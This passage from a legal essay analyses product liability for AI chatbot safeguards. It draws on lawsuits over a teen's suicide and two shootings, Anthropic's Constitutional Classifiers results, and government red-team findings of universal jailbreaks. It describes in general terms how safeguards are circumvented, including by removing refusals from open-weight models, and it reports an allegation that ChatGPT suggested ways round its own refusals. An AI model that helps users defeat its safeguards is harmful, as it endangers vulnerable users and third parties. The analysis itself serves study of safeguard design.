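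The terms are weak evidence that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids something has evidently thought of it. The age rule would help OpenAI more if the company had checked his age. The repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, since it shows that a safeguard often worked. But the family's case is about the answers where it didn't, and they allege that ChatGPT itself gave him the idea for getting round its refusals. If they can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to put all the blame on him for following the suggestion.

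On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. This admission may be more damaging than anything in the transcripts, because a long conversation is an ordinary way to use ChatGPT. The post also came too late to lower anyone's expectations before Adam's death.

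### Circumvention and ordinary failure

If a safeguard stops working after 200 sincere messages, "jailbreak" is the wrong word for the failure, because nobody attacked the safeguard. An expert could test for this by replaying long conversations in which users don't try to get around the safeguard. If the model gave a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 such users when they raised suicide in their first message, but to 40 in 1,000 when they raised it after 200 messages about school and family, misuse couldn't explain the difference.

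Users who rephrase a question after a refusal are harder to classify. Many have good reasons, because models refuse so many harmless requests. A patient who adds that she has ten days of pills left, for example, is only supplying context. A court should therefore hesitate to treat persistence as an attack. Evidence that a user had copied a known jailbreak from a website, or had spent hours varying a request to see what got through, would support the misuse defence much better.

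One conversation can include both kinds of failure. If a chatbot gives a user thirty harmful answers before he tries to deceive it and ten afterwards, his deception is a poor defence to the first thirty. If the user died, a jury would have to decide which answers contributed to his death.

### What people expect of a safeguard

Under the expectation test, a safeguard does not have to stop every jailbreak attempt, because few people believe that any lock or filter is perfect. A rule that treated each successful jailbreak as proof of a defect would bring back Geistfeld's perfection tax.

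When an ordinary attempt gets around a safeguard, jurors hardly need an expert to tell them that the product is less safe than people assume. A chatbot might, for example, refuse to help someone hurt himself and then agree when he asks again more politely. If the company advertises parental controls or a special mode for teenagers, people will expect the product to be even safer.

Most people have no settled belief about how well a safeguard should withstand a determined attempt to get around it. They might expect it to hold for ten minutes but not for a month, and nobody can tell from everyday experience whether six hours is good. A California judge who followed *Soule* would therefore probably not let the jury apply the consumer expectations test, and the claimant would have to rely on the risk-utility test.

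It is also odd to ask what the user expected when he was trying to make the safeguard fail, because if he succeeded, the product did what he wanted. The test has to concern the expectations of either ordinary users, including parents who let their children use the chatbot, or people outside the conversation.

Third parties have more reason than users to want strong safeguards. If only third parties' expectations counted, almost any successful attack would show a defect, but a company judged only by its users' expectations could defend weak safeguards by proving that its customers liked them. *Elmore*, the California case that let bystanders sue, does not settle how to combine the two sets of expectations, because drivers and bystanders alike want a car to stay under control. The choice of whose expectations count can decide a claim, as in *Phillips*, where the two-year-old's family lost in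 strict liability because the maker had not intended the lighter for him.

### The Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings

Lawsuits over a gunman's April 2025 attack on Florida State University will test how far an AI company must protect strangers from its users. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In September, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the same shooting. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn anyone that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

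A woman whose husband died in the attack has told a federal court that OpenAI can't rely on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech, but other trial judges don't have to follow her. The court appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December.

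OpenAI's argument about what it knew answers a negligence claim better than a design claim. But for a design claim, the claimant would need to identify a safeguard that could have distinguished the user's conversations from those of hunters, crime novelists and worried students. If each question looked harmless, the user may never have had to get round a safeguard, and the complaint would be that OpenAI's safeguards did not assess the conversation as a whole. Newer models may do this better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

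Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive. In September, the attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop the company developing models, according to *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026). In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) writes that the lawsuit probably gives other claimants a strategy to follow, whether it wins or loses.

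The Tumbler Ridge suits provide more evidence about safeguards. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the attack. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff had discussed calling the police but decided against it. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the company's motion to dismiss, in which OpenAI denies that it has the special duty of a psychotherapist, who may have to warn others when a patient threatens a particular person.

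It also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures don't give a failure rate without the number of dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered. If it answered 20, the safeguards failed about 1 per cent of the time, and if it answered 600, they failed about 25 per cent of the time. The refusals may also help the claimants, because so many to one person are a strong sign that she needed more help than refusals could give.

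The claimants say that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new model, said she would switch to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90 per cent less. If OpenAI is right, better safeguards may have driven her to a competitor with worse ones, and the claimants will have to show that what ChatGPT had already told her contributed to the attack.

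### Constitutional Classifiers

The risk-utility test requires evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of better safeguards. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its safeguards against Claude helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To build these safeguards, the company writes a list of what it allows and forbids, has Claude generate many examples of each, and trains separate filters on the examples. The filters check what users write and what Claude answers.

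Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of filters against 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, so they prevented about 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They also increased computation by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, although the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

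The success rate per attempt can be misleading, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, more than half of attackers would succeed within 16 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can investigate or ban someone who keeps setting off its filters, so a court should consider what happens after repeated attempts as well as after the first.

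Anthropic also invited the public to attack a demonstration version. The filters held for five days, but over the next two, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across many requests. The 339 participants who passed at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which gave them some help that a criminal would lack.

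*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a larger filter, which checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. The table compares the two generations, using figures from the paper and from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

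| Measure | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in the 2025 test (86% without filters) | 4.4% | – |
| Serious weaknesses found per million attempts by human testers | 18.7 | 5.1 |
| Refusals, as first reported | 0.38 points added | 0.05% of traffic |
| Refusals, as measured in the 2026 paper | 0.073% of traffic | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |

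The first row has no figure for the successor because Cunningham and colleagues counted the weaknesses that testers discovered, a number that cannot be compared with the share of attacks that worked. Refusals fell by 87 per cent in Anthropic's headline comparison, but by only about a third in the paper's own figures for both systems.

The evidence that the successor is harder to break is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 on the new one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The large fall in cost is much better established, and it may matter more for the alternative-design test.

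### When a cheaper safeguard changes the verdict

Suppose a company spends 1 billion dollars a year on computing and receives 10 billion harmless requests, each worth a dollar to the user. It has no filters against requests for help with weapons. Adding filters would cost the company 237 million dollars in computing at the first generation's reported rates, and needless refusals would cost its users 38 million, for a total of 275 million. The total would be about 15 million at the successor's rates.

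Suppose either set of filters would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. Under the cost-benefit formula, leaving the filters out was tolerable at the 2025 price but is a defect at the 2026 price, even though the company's model is no more dangerous and its users behave as they did before.

The estimate of harm is the weakest part of this calculation. For weapons, it means multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny probability that nobody can measure. But the cheaper the safeguard, the lower the probability a jury has to accept to find it worthwhile. If a catastrophe would cost 100 billion dollars, filters at the 2025 price are worthwhile only if they have at least a 1 in 364 chance of preventing one each year. At the 2026 price, a chance of about 1 in 6,700 is enough.

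A rival could fairly ask for time to build and test its own version of the method, which Anthropic published in January 2026. It could also point out that the 1 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's models and might be higher for a small company, though both arguments get weaker every month.

The figures also can't simply be applied to a case like *Raine*. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a chemical weapon, so a filter can block the subject fairly bluntly. But the bereaved, nurses, people who need to tell somebody how they feel and many others have good reasons to talk about suicide. A filter for that subject would make more mistakes, and cutting off someone in distress can itself do harm. The parents would need an expert to test such a filter on these conversations.

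### How much effort safeguards withstand

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI companies' safeguards by attacking them, with the companies' cooperation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though the effort required varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one and more than 7 hours for the other.

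Later results were similar. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring AISI tested the GPT-5.5 safeguards meant to prevent help with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

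AISI has never found a safeguard that nobody can break, so a claimant can't plausibly argue that a reasonable developer would have built one. But AISI also found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. It even found malicious requests that some models answered without any jailbreak. A developer whose safeguards fail within minutes therefore can't plausibly argue that all safeguards are that weak.

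AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money developers put into their defences. More capable models were hardly any more robust, and capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. This supports a claimant who argues that the developer could have chosen to protect its model better. It also means a company can't expect its next model to be harder to jailbreak simply because it is more capable.

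A developer's later models can provide similar evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, so Astra would have avoided 79 per cent of the older model's failures. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, which makes it harder to argue that the extra safety made the model less useful. The company says the improvement extends to longer exchanges, where it had admitted that its safeguards weakened.

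OpenAI could answer that it used new training techniques, which may not have existed when it built the older model. It also has other layers of protection, so the whole product stops a larger share of attacks than the model alone refuses. A claimant should therefore measure how much effort it took to break the complete service.

### Models with downloadable weights

A company that publishes a model's weights loses control over most of its safeguards. AISI notes that users who download the model can cheaply remove its trained refusals with basic techniques and switch off any separate filters, and that the developer can't repair a weakness in copies it doesn't host. Filters such as the Constitutional Classifiers are therefore a weak alternative design for such a model, because anyone who wants to misuse it can run it without them.

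Someone who fine-tunes the refusals away has changed the product, unlike someone who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot. A developer would cite *Robinson*, in which the maker was not liable for the hole in its safety gate. A claimant would cite *Lopez* and argue that the refusals were as easy to remove as the forklift's guard. The claimant seems to have the better comparison, but she still has to explain how the developer could have made the refusals harder to remove, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

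Developers could leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that users have less to unlock. In 2025 AISI saw early evidence that this can work without losing much that is useful. In October 2026 it reported that the method was effective and selective for downloadable models of proteins, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Filtering would do even less to prevent a model from encouraging suicide, because that takes only ordinary language, which no developer can filter out, rather than the specialist knowledge needed to help with a biological weapon.

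The other obvious alternative is to keep the weights on the company's servers. The developer would argue under section 2(b) that a hosted model is a different product. A hospital may want to run a model without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers may need to examine or alter the weights. A court could still find that a developer should have hosted an especially dangerous model, but it would have to weigh what these users would lose. If an equally capable model was already available for download, the claimant would also struggle to show that withholding this one would have prevented the attack.

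The Future of Life Institute's product bill would have courts consider a developer's safeguards against misuse, but a claimant may have a stronger case in negligence when users can easily remove those safeguards. She could argue that the developer released the weights without finding out what people could do with them once the refusals were removed.
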